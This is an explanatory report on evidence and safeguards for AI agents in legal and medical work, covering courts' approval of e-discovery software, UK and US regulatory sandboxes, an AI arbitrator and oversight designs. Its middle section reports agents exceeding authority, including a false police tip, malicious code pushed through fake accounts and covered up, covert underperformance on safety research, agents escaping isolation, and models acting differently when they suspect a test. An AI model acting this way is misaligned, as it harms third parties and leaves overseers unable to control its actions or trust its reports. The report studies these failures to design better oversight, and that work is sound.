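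Judge Andrew Peck, of the federal court in Manhattan, approved the method in February 2012 in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a sex discrimination case involving about three million emails. Both sides had accepted the software in principle but disagreed about how to use it. Peck compared it with the realistic alternatives instead of demanding perfection. Under the plan, lawyers would finally check a random sample of 2,399 discarded documents. Two months later, in *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*, a Virginia court allowed the method over the other side's objections. In 2015 Peck wrote in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* that a party's right to use it on its own documents was settled law. The High Court in London approved the method in 2016 in *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property*.

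The final check on the discards is called an elusion test, because it estimates how many relevant documents eluded the software. Suppose the review finds 60,000 relevant documents and discards 900,000. Lawyers read a random 1,500 of the discards and find 15 relevant ones, or 1%. The whole pile therefore probably holds about 9,000. Recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found, is

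60,000 ÷ (60,000 + 9,000) ≈ 87%.

With only 15 relevant documents in the sample, the number missed could plausibly be from about 5,000 to 15,000, which puts recall between 80% and 92%. The estimate also depends on how accurately the lawyers read the sample. If they overlook one relevant document in three, the software missed about 13,500, and recall is 82%. The percentage also doesn't show which documents were missed, so lawyers look at what the 15 documents contain, since a single email admitting fault would be a reason to search again.

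Little of this carries over to legal advice. Disclosure consists of many separate yes-or-no decisions, and a lawyer can settle each by reading one document. Most importantly, someone can check what the software missed by sampling the documents it rejected, but there is no similar set to sample for the arguments an agent overlooked when advising on a contract. A court may also accept a search that misses 13% of relevant documents, since a perfect one would cost too much, but no client would accept advice that missed 13% of filing deadlines. In advocacy, one bad answer to a judge can lose the case, even if the agent's answers are good on average.

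The method transfers better to tasks that involve sorting. An agent that searches 10,000 contracts for change-of-control clauses leaves a set of contracts in which it found none. A debt recovery service similarly leaves a set of people it told not to sue.

### What the SRA has authorised, and on what evidence

The SRA authorised Garfield, the English debt recovery firm, after an eight-month examination that, according to Legal Futures, covered the product, the people and the risks. It checked that the firm had ways to control the quality of its work, keep clients' information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. The SRA's announcement gives no error rate or pass mark. The evidence was therefore mostly about how the firm would catch mistakes, with very little about how many the system made.

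The SRA could accept this because the risk was kept small. Garfield handles only debts of up to £10,000, cannot propose case law, and needs the client's approval for each step. Its founder, Philip Young, told Thomas that a rule-based expert system has overall control, with the language model working inside it. This should prevent some errors altogether, because ordinary software can calculate a deadline the same way every time.

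Garfield's results since then are encouraging but hard to interpret. According to Slaughter and May, clients started more than 600 claims in just over a year, and Garfield says it has recovered or resolved more than £500,000. Solicitor News' *SRA-regulated AI law firm wins first court case* reports that the freelance consultant who won £7,000 at trial spent about £400. The £500,000 works out to roughly £830 per claim started, but without the sums claimed and the number of claims lost or abandoned, nobody can tell whether a solicitor would have recovered more.

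Young's remark that lawyers rarely change Garfield's documents has the same weakness. Few changes could mean that the drafts are good or that the lawyers have stopped reading closely. The firm could find out which by planting errors in a few drafts and counting how many its lawyers catch before the documents go out.

LawFairy, the immigration firm that the SRA authorised in February 2026, has gone further in removing lawyers, but it uses a different kind of software. According to Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*, the system applies fixed rules written by the firm's founder, Raj Panasar, who prefers not to call it AI. The firm charges £149 to report whether someone qualifies for a visa. Panasar says the system needs no ongoing supervision because the firm tested it thousands of times, with immigration lawyers among the testers.

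This argument is much stronger for fixed rules than for a language model. LawFairy's system always gives the same answer to the same facts, whereas a language model can give different answers to the same question. A test that LawFairy's system passed last month therefore still holds unless the law or the code has changed. But fixed rules can be wrong, and a user can give the wrong dates. Sönke Lund, the lawyer who raised the problem of uncoded exceptions, also doubts that existing complaints systems suit disputes in which no lawyer exercised any judgment.

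Other permissions are narrower. In April 2025 the SRA gave solicitors employed by the company Valla a two-year waiver to handle claims with AI's help. The government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab*, a sandbox that began with legal services, opened for applications in August 2026, according to its official guidance. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the legal regulators, says companies will be able to test products in real conditions under supervision. However, the Ministry of Justice confirmed to Solicitor News that taking part is not a form of approval and that existing rules still apply. The SRA had asked for any such sandbox to build evidence the whole market could share. If the lab publishes error rates, it could supply evidence that the authorisations so far have lacked.

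### Six years of experiments in Utah and Arizona

Utah's Supreme Court has run a legal sandbox since August 2020, separate from the one that covers Doctronic. It lets companies offer legal services that the usual rules forbid. *Utah Sandbox Evaluation*, by IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver, reports more than 76,000 services and only 14 complaints by January 2024. Nine of the complaints involved a defined harm to a consumer, or about one for every 8,400 services. Three audits of the services found no material harm.

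These figures support letting new kinds of provider into the market, but they are not evidence that AI can work unsupervised. LawNext's *Five Years After Reform, Stanford Study Offers Comprehensive Look at Legal Innovation* (2025) reports that no company in the sandbox was running advanced software without a lawyer's oversight. The explanation given in the Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026) is that the sandbox opened years before most advanced AI platforms existed.

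The group's draft report also calls the system for measuring consumer harm "challenging and incomplete" and advises against relying on complaints alone. Checking companies before they start and auditing them afterwards took a great deal of staff time. This is a problem for Utah because complaints miss too much harm and the better methods are hard to scale.

Events in Arizona support the warning about complaints. In 2020 the state ended its ban on law firms with owners who are not lawyers. Most of the firms this allowed have little to do with AI agents, though Merken (2025), in *Legal AI startup Eudia opens law firm under Arizona program*, describes one that equips its lawyers with Eudia's AI. The Stanford study had found that only two Arizona firms faced formal discipline, over procedure and oversight. LawNext's *Arizona Republic Investigation Finds Consumer Harm, Loopholes and Conflicts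 of Interest* (2026) then described clients across the country who said that firms licensed in Arizona had mistreated or misled them. Reporters who looked for unhappy clients found problems that the official record had made look rare, although their investigation can't show how common those problems were. Bloomberg Law's *Arizona ABS Law Firms Face New Limits on Out-of-State Business* (2026) reports that the state's judicial council tightened the rules in March 2026. Firms must now do legal work themselves instead of only referring clients elsewhere, and must serve at least some people in Arizona.

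Utah may loosen its approach to legal AI. According to the Utah Supreme Court's *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026), the justices seemed interested in exempting some legal AI from the ban on unauthorised practice and were open to using disclaimers. But a disclaimer provides no evidence of whether the advice is any good. The working group has also heard from the state's AI office, which writes reporting duties into each company's agreement, including measures of safety and effectiveness in some cases (Utah Supreme Court minutes, January). If an exemption came with similar duties, the court would at least have evidence for deciding whether to keep it.

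### The AI arbitrator

Arbitrators are private judges whose decisions the parties agree in advance to accept. The American Arbitration Association and its international division, together known as the AAA-ICDR, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It handles only two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone (AAA-ICDR, 2025). Sinnott, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, notes that both sides must opt in.

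The AAA-ICDR system consists of several AI agents extensively trained on human reasoning, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). It first summarises each side's submissions, and the parties check the summaries. It then analyses the claims and evidence, applies the law and drafts an award. Under the procedure in the AAA-ICDR fact sheet, a human arbitrator with special training reviews the draft, revises it as needed and issues the final award, so no award takes effect without human approval.

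The savings are the only quantified part of the case for the AI arbitrator. Troutman's *The AI Arbitrator* reports that the association expected cases to take 20% to 25% less time and cost at least 35% less, though Mayer Brown considered the results uncertain. These forecasts don't measure whether the awards are right. The most useful figures from 2026 would be the share of draft awards that human arbitrators changed and the amounts of money involved.

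Court challenges are a poor substitute for those figures, because courts seldom overturn an arbitrator for getting the law wrong, though they do care who made the decision. A Canadian court has set aside an award because the arbitrator relied too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the difficulty of telling how much reliance is too much when the award contains no invented cases. A human arbitrator who adopts a draft unchanged may have examined it carefully or barely read it.

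The association could test the system on closed cases that had been kept out of its training data. Two human arbitrators would decide each case separately, without seeing the original award or the AI's draft. If their awards typically differed by 10% of the sum in dispute, the AI's awards should differ from theirs by about the same amount. Documents-only cases suit this test unusually well because the arbitrators would have the same material as the AI.

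### An evidence package for small debt claims

Suppose a firm like Garfield wants its agent to handle debts of up to £10,000 from the first letter to default judgment. A solicitor would take over if the debtor filed a defence.

For the first test, independent solicitors would prepare 300 old files, each with a serious defect, such as an expired time limit, the wrong defendant, a debt already paid or an easily missed complaint about the work in an email. They would mix these with ordinary files and keep the set secret. An agent that stopped at all 300 would probably miss fewer than 1% of such defects.

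At first, a solicitor would correct and approve every document the agent drafted for live claims. The firm would keep the agent's original draft next to the final version and grade each change as trivial or serious. Other solicitors would then check 3,000 of the original drafts without knowing what the first solicitor had changed. If they found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors would probably be below one in 1,000 drafts. At 20 minutes a draft, the check would take 1,000 hours, which is expensive for one small firm but reasonable for a regulator or a group of firms.

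The firm would also run an elusion test on the people it turned away. Suppose the agent advised 2,000 people not to sue, and solicitors reviewed a random 300 of them and found 12 with good claims. At that rate, about 80 of the 2,000 would have lost a claim worth bringing. Their claims would not appear in court records, and few would complain, since they believed the advice. The reviewers should telephone the people in the sample as well as read their files, in case the agent never asked for an important document.

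If the agent passed these tests, a trial could randomly assign new claims either to a solicitor who approves each step or to the agent, with a solicitor reviewing its work afterwards. The main outcome would be whether the client had received the money a year later, because a judgment against someone who can't pay is worth little. If solicitors recovered the debt in half of their claims, and the firm would accept a recovery rate up to five percentage points worse in return for a lower price, the trial would need about 1,600 claims in each group. At the pace of Garfield's first year, that would take around five years, so several firms would have to pool their claims or a court would have to run the trial. Success would justify reviewing only a sample of the agent's work on this task, but not on defended claims or housing disputes.

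The trial must also count harm to the defendants. A client will not complain about winning a judgment for money that nobody owed, and a defendant who moved house may not learn of it until a lender refuses them credit. Counting the default judgments that courts later cancel would miss defendants who never apply to have them cancelled. Researchers would therefore need to trace a random sample of defendants in both groups, ask whether the papers arrived, and have a solicitor review the evidence for the debt.

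Nobody currently collects most of this information. Court files show who won but not what a settlement was worth or whether anyone paid. Law firms have little reason to keep an agent's uncorrected drafts, and less reason to publish them. A regulator could require both as a condition of authorisation, along with the number of claims handled, so that it could calculate the rate of complaints. Clients' identities and advice would have to stay confidential, so firms would send the regulator the counts and let an outside solicitor inspect a random sample of the underlying files.

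## Whether agents keep within their instructions and report honestly

Most tests of medical and legal agents measure whether their decisions are right. But an agent can make the right decision and still act without authority, or give a false account of what it did. A doctor who checks a sample of an agent's prescription renewals relies on the agent's own records, so a false record can keep the doctor from finding problems.

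In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published reports of agents that did things nobody had asked for or wanted. The incidents happened in tests and inside the companies, not in supervised professional work, so they are only indirect evidence of how agents would behave in a clinic or law firm.

### Acting without authority

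On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up tasks for random web pages and carried them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description.

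Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own logs 72 days later. The police website had marked the tip as spam, and officers didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A similar delay in legal or medical work could cause harm. A defendant in England normally has 14 days to respond to a claim, so an unauthorised claim could lead to a default judgment within 72 days. In that time, a patient could also take most of a 90-day supply of a drug that nobody had approved.

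Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, some involving US government websites, and says all of them had minimal impact. Anthropic calls most of this conduct "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. In a clinic, an agent authorized only to renew lisinopril might find a potassium result missing and order the blood test itself. The test might be sensible, but no clinician would know to look for the result. In a law firm, an agent might file a claim just before the time limit even though the client had not yet replied to a request for approval.

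Such actions are hard to find afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had entered outside systems without permission during tests. A scan of about 141,000 records found three cases but missed a set of records containing a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious. A law firm that reads one file in twenty has a 5% chance of seeing a single unauthorised letter.

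### Knowing the rule and breaking it

The most serious incident occurred when UK AISI gave several models a cybersecurity challenge with internet access. AISI reported in August that an agent acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to its Mythos 5 model, which AISI had run 43 times with the model's cybersecurity safeguards off.

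In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. According to Scientific American, the maintainer rejected the code, and when someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

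AISI researchers later reran the episode in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They added to the model's summary of its earlier work up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With more of this information, Mythos 5 was more likely to say, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person, but it continued just as often. It attacked in 3 of 25 runs even when explicitly instructed not to. It often claimed that the maintainer was simulated, and all the clearly invalid reasons the researchers recorded were arguments for that claim.

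If this carries over to professional work, an ethics exam would reveal little about how an agent will act. The agent could correctly answer that a solicitor needs the client's approval to sue, then treat the client's approval of an earlier letter as approval of the claim. Long cases add another risk, because agents replace their earlier work with summaries when it becomes too long to process. A summary may reduce a client's instruction from the first day to one line, which the agent might not follow.

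Anthropic said of similar incidents in its own tests that such conduct was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is reasonable about the attacks themselves, but the faulty reasoning could still occur in ordinary use, since any agent with a deadline may have to work out whether it has permission to act.

### False records and poor work

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some AI safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as research into making AI more capable, but about 10% when described as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap. The drop was associated with the model's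 ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

In some of the case studies, the model acted on a motivation of its own, against the user's instructions. A legal agent that did so might favour one kind of client, for example by researching landlords' cases less thoroughly than tenants' without saying so. A solicitor who objects to a case can often decline it, and the client can then hire someone else. Landlords who didn't know the agent was biased would have no reason to do that.

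A supervising solicitor who read one thin memorandum would probably assume the question was difficult. Suppose 80% of the agent's memoranda for tenants were complete, but only 74% of those for landlords. The firm would have to assess about 770 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could probably assess fewer if it gave the agent each dispute twice, once for each side.

### Why teams of agents check less

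A clinic might use separate agents to take histories, renew prescriptions and follow up with patients. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that such teams can act less safely than a single agent. They asked either one Claude agent or a team of nine to build software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to meet.

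With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' software. That is 16 or 17 more missed cases among the 28 test patients with sepsis. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and five points or less with the two least capable ones.

Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on patient records and less likely to fix a harm when they found one. The gap shrank to 4 points when the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

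Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change any part of it.

These results may not apply to every team. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview's gap was only 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of it. The study used only Claude models, and a hospital would normally decide for itself how to balance cost against missed cases. Still, a law firm could easily have the same problem if its research and drafting agents each left the deadline to the other. The firm could make one agent or one solicitor responsible for the deadline, though the study did not test a human in that role.

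### Sorell's argument about legal agents

In *Legal agentic AI and the problem of rule-bending or breaking* (Legal Futures, 2026), the philosopher Tom Sorell and two colleagues ask what such incidents mean for lawyers. They argue that the training of general models has not prioritised keeping to rules while completing a user's task. Their example of legal use is Zack Shapiro, an American lawyer who uses Claude instead of several junior lawyers to handle company sales. The evening before one sale closed, the buyer's lawyers demanded new terms. Within minutes, Claude found that two of the terms contradicted statements the buyer had already confirmed.

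Legal work is especially exposed to this problem because so much of it is following rules. An agent rewarded in training for finishing the deal might leave out an inconvenient disclosure. Shapiro reviews Claude's drafts, so he could still catch the omission, but he no longer has junior lawyers who read the same documents and might have noticed it first.

Newer models do not always do this less. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the full attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% or less for three later Anthropic models. But the rate rose among OpenAI's models, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra usually wrote that its tools were returning fake results, so it might act differently on a real system. Even so, a law firm cannot assume that the next update will behave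 better, and frequent updates are part of why Shapiro prefers general models.

Another reply is that narrow permissions limit the damage. An agent with no means of filing a claim cannot file one without authority. UK AISI took this approach when it tightened internet access before resuming most of its tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Narrow permissions work well against unauthorised actions but poorly against dishonest reports, because an agent needs no extra permission to write a false note or do thin research.

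Narrow permissions can also make an agent look more trustworthy than it is. GPT-5.5 never attempted the full attack, but the main reason it gave was practical obstacles, not that the attack would be harmful or outside its task. If an agent has a clean record only because the software blocked it, that record is weak evidence of how it will behave with more access.

### When a model suspects a test

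The low rates for Anthropic's newer models may partly reflect their ability to recognise tests. In the simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model acts as intended) in only 2% of runs, while the later Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether these models behave better in general or only when they suspect a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

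The problem appears to be growing. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, said that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when they added it. Monitoring agents in use may not make up for what tests miss. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

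If an agent behaves better when it suspects a test, a clean trial before release is weaker evidence of how it will behave in live use. Suppose an agent handles 3,000 supervised renewals without an unauthorised action, which would normally rule out a rate above 0.1%. If it suspected a test in 90% of those cases, and would never exceed its authority while it did, only the other 300 cases are informative, and they rule out only a rate above 1%. Researchers may not know which cases those are. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they have recognised a test.

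That calculation is a worst case. Real patient cases with misspelt drug names look less like a test than staged scenarios do, and an agent may sometimes suspect it is being tested during live use too. Recognising a test also distorts accuracy scores less than evidence about conduct, because it does not help an agent diagnose a disease it knows nothing about.

Silent running only partly solves the problem, because researchers learn what the agent would recommend but not how it would act with a working connection to the pharmacy. Bad conduct in a test should still count against an agent. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat it as important evidence even when the model's output describes the situation as a simulation.

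### What live records could settle

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access until it had built new tests and closer monitoring.

To measure such failures, a clinic or law firm would need to log every action its agent took or attempted, including those the software blocked, and compare each with what the agent was authorized to do. It would also need to check the agent's account of its work against records the agent cannot change, such as those held by a pharmacy, laboratory or court.

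If staff checked 5% of 30,000 cases and found no unauthorised action, they could rule out only a rate above one in 500, whereas checking every case could rule out a rate above one in 10,000. Software could compare every order and filing with the outside records, but a lawyer would still have to read a sample of the research to judge whether it was thorough enough.

Researchers could then compare the same version of an agent in tests and in live use. Suppose it exceeded its authority 30 times in 30,000 test cases and 90 times in 30,000 similar live cases. Chance could not plausibly explain that difference, and regulators would have to assume that tests understate the problem. If the two rates were close for several versions in a row, regulators would have good reason to rely on tests of the next version.

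## Arrangements that could replace approval of every decision

A clinic or law firm that stops approving each decision can still limit what the agent does, pass doubtful cases to people, check a sample of the work and suspend the service when something goes wrong. Each of these safeguards misses some kinds of error, so a service would normally combine several. Somebody also has to compensate the people harmed by the errors that get through.

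### Limits on what the agent may do

In a 2026 LawFuel opinion article, *Legal AI Agents Need Matter-Specific Authority Budgets*, Gleb Tsipursky proposes giving an agent an "authority budget" for each legal matter, which limits what it may do without human approval. For example, a research agent could look up cases but not contact the court or the client, and a billing agent could flag odd entries but not move money.

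For the plumber's £3,000 claim, the budget might let the agent read one folder, send the debtor two reminders and agree to instalments over three months. The agent would need a solicitor's approval to issue the claim or accept less than £2,800. The budget should also cap totals, because an agent allowed to offer a £100 discount could otherwise offer ten of them.

A budget written only into an agent's instructions is weak protection, since agents sometimes break instructions. Software has to enforce the budget by withholding the access an agent would need to exceed it, and even that can fail. Tsipursky cites an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during cybersecurity tests found and used an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Few law firms will run anything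 like those tests, but a firm should still try to break the limits it sets on its agents before relying on them.

Limits take little effort once they are in place, but somebody has to set them for each matter. If they are too tight, the agent will keep asking for permission, and a busy solicitor may start granting it without reading the requests. Limits also don't prevent mistakes within the agent's authority, such as a reminder letter that states the wrong sum.

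### When the agent should pass a case to a person

An agent that escalates cases needs a threshold, the level of risk or doubt at which it stops and refers the case. Developers can set one by having the agent score the risk of past cases with known outcomes, then counting the cases it would have referred at each level.

Suppose an agent scores 10,000 requests for repeat prescriptions from 0 to 100, and 20 of the requests are dangerous to renew.

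| Agent refers scores of | Requests referred | Dangerous requests referred | Dangerous requests missed | Needless referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 200 | 12 | 8 | 188 |
| 50 or more | 1,000 | 18 | 2 | 982 |
| 20 or more | 3,000 | 19 | 1 | 2,981 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 50 sends doctors 800 more requests, six of them dangerous. If each request takes five minutes to review, that is about 11 hours of work for each additional dangerous one. Lowering the threshold again, to 20, takes about 167 hours of work for one more dangerous request.

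In principle, the agent should refer a request whenever

*p* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that renewal is dangerous, *H* is the harm a referral would prevent and *C* is the cost of the referral. If a referral costs $10 and prevents harm valued at $50,000, the agent should refer any request with more than a one-in-5,000 chance of danger. That would justify the lowest threshold in the table, since one in 2,000 of the extra referrals is dangerous.

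But needless referrals can also make doctors less careful. If doctors recognise 90% of the dangerous requests when the threshold is 50, they stop about 16. If the extra harmless referrals at a threshold of 20 lower that share to 80%, they stop about 15. The more cautious agent would then leave patients slightly worse off.

Grow Therapy, an American company, offers patients an AI coach between therapy sessions. Its safety system was interrupting people who described panic-like symptoms and directing them to crisis services they did not need. Clinicians noticed the pattern, and the company raised the threshold for interrupting. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026), three of whose five authors work for the company, reports that needless interruptions fell without weakening the detection of genuine concerns, but gives no figures for either.

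No threshold for referring cases to a person helps when the agent lacks relevant information, such as a patient's potassium level. The only way to find these cases is to check some of those the agent did not refer.

### Signing off the plan later

A doctor can also approve an agent's plan before it takes effect without having been present when the agent questioned the patient. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this delayed sign-off in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, using a version of Google's AMIE called guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE).

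g-AMIE consists of three agents. The first takes the patient's history. The second reads every message before the patient does and rewrites any that contains individual medical advice, such as a diagnosis or a suggested drug. After the conversation, the third writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A doctor then reads these alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

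The study used 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient three times by text, once with g-AMIE, once with a doctor who had recently entered independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human clinicians had to avoid giving advice. More experienced doctors then reviewed all the notes without knowing who had written them, and independent doctors rated the results.

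| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Patient message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

An AI grader scored the diagnoses, but the independent doctors also rated g-AMIE's diagnoses highest. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a doctor about 40% less time than a full consultation by text. But the consultation times came from an earlier study, and doctors may work faster when they can speak to the patient.

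The reviewing doctors improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only four cases (6.7%) and made them worse in 13 (21.7%). This fits the concern that reviewers can make good work worse. But the reviewers also consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up or recalled incorrectly, and they often added advice to seek more urgent care. Comparing only the diagnoses would undervalue those changes.

The independent doctors rated the reviewers' decisions favourably in only half of g-AMIE's cases, mostly because they thought the reviewers had edited the notes poorly. Reviewers found the work tiring, partly because g-AMIE wrote long notes, and complained that they could not contact the patient. A better version would let the reviewer send the patient a question before deciding.

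The comparison also put the human clinicians at a disadvantage, because doctors normally discuss possible diagnoses as they go and nobody had trained these clinicians to avoid doing so. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

In October 2026, The Lancet published Google's Boston study of AMIE with real patients (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). The study did not test delayed sign-off, because a doctor watched every conversation live. A larger randomised study may be more informative. Google announced it in February with Included Health, an online care company (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*). It was still running in August, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual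 clinical consultations*.

Delayed sign-off suits only cases that can wait, so the agent must also recognise emergencies, such as crushing chest pain, and escalate them at once. The health company Alan takes a middle course with its chatbot, Mo. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, as Vedadi and colleagues describe. This is safer for the patient but requires doctors to be constantly available.

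A law firm could use delayed sign-off in much the same way. An agent would interview the client and draft the claim, and a solicitor would decide later whether to advise suing. The agent would have to calculate the time limit for suing during the interview, because the claim could expire before the solicitor reads it.

### What a sample can find

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, two of which are seriously wrong, and a doctor reads a random 100. The chance that the sample misses both errors is

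900/1,000 × 899/999 ≈ 81%,

so it has only a 19% chance of including either one. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the doctor would have to read about 780 of the decisions, which saves little work. Doctronic's planned monthly samples, which cover at most 10% of renewals, would therefore leave most rare errors undiscovered.

Sampling is much better at finding common faults. If the agent forgets to ask about side effects in 5% of cases, a random sample of 100 cases will almost certainly include one where it did. Sampling can also detect drift, a gradual change in the agent's performance. Suppose its usual error rate is 2%, and the clinic investigates whenever a month's sample of 100 contains five or more errors. If the rate rises to 6%, the clinic has a 72% chance of noticing within a month and a 92% chance within two. If the rate stays at 2%, the clinic will still investigate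 about one month in twenty.

Reviewers can find more errors by concentrating on the cases most likely to contain them. At Grow Therapy, a language model scores every conversation with the coach, and clinicians read more of those that score badly, run unusually long or trigger a safety alert. Over about 350,000 conversations, they judged conversations flagged by the model to be of lower quality about four times as often as the rest.

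If a checker that good flagged a tenth of all cases, reviewers who read them would find about 31% of the poor ones, compared with 10% if they read a random tenth. For the two serious errors above, the chance of finding at least one would rise from 19% to about 52%. This assumes that serious errors are as easy to flag as poor conversations, an assumption that Scult and colleagues did not test.

Clinicians at Grow Therapy also read a random sample of the unflagged conversations, and any service that uses targeted sampling should do the same. Without that sample, nobody would know what the checker misses or how often the agent goes wrong overall.

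### A second AI as checker

Unlike a human reviewer, a second AI can check every decision before it takes effect. Scult and colleagues cite research showing that even motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. In Grow Therapy's service, one language model writes the coach's reply while another checks the patient's message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts or violence at home. If the second model finds a serious sign, the software pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line and alerts the patient's therapist.

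A checker is much less useful when it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent errs in 2% of decisions. If the checker catches 90% of those errors, 0.2% of decisions are still wrong. But if the checker misses half of the errors because it shares the agent's blind spot, and catches 90% of the rest, 1.1% are still wrong. A firm that assumed the checker's mistakes were independent of the agent's would have more than five times as many errors as it expected.

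Grow Therapy's clinicians found that its AI coach agreed too readily with patients' complaints about other people, especially in long conversations. Language models commonly do this, so a model checking the coach might have made the same mistake. The company reduced how much of the earlier conversation the coach could use, and reports that the coach became less likely to take sides.

A firm can reduce the errors that an agent and its checker share by using a model from another company for the checker, though models trained on similar text may still have similar faults. Giving the checker different information probably helps more. If the agent relies on what a patient says about her medicines, the checker could look at pharmacy and laboratory records. A legal checker could start from the client's original emails instead of the agent's summary. Ordinary software is better than a second language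 model for checks it can do, such as those for filing deadlines or drug allergies, because it does not share a language model's weaknesses.

Firms can measure the overlap by planting errors in the agent's work and counting how many the checker catches. Some should be errors the agent has made itself, since errors a tester invents may be easier to spot.

### Logs, incident reports and stopping rules

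Dinc and Ardic describe three levels of monitoring for medical agents. Software can check each case for missing data or contradictions. Staff can watch for unusual patterns across the service, such as doctors overruling the agent more often. Longer-term monitoring can show whether performance is declining or is worse for some groups of patients. All three depend on logs of the agent's inputs, its actions and the software version in use.

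Logs won't show that a patient fainted at home, so the service also needs reports from patients, pharmacists, clients and opposing parties. In Utah, Doctronic sends the state a monthly report that includes cases in which the AI and the doctors disagreed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can require changes if it sees a risk. As doctors check fewer prescription renewals, the monthly reports will include fewer disagreements, so reports from outside the company will matter more.

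A stopping rule sets out in advance the conditions for halting the service. Without one, a company whose patient has just died must decide whether to halt the service and lose revenue while its staff are still arguing over whether the AI was to blame. In the Boston study, Brodeur and colleagues planned a pause after the first ten patients and recruited no more until staff had read every transcript. A planned pause is useful because it happens even if nobody has noticed a problem.

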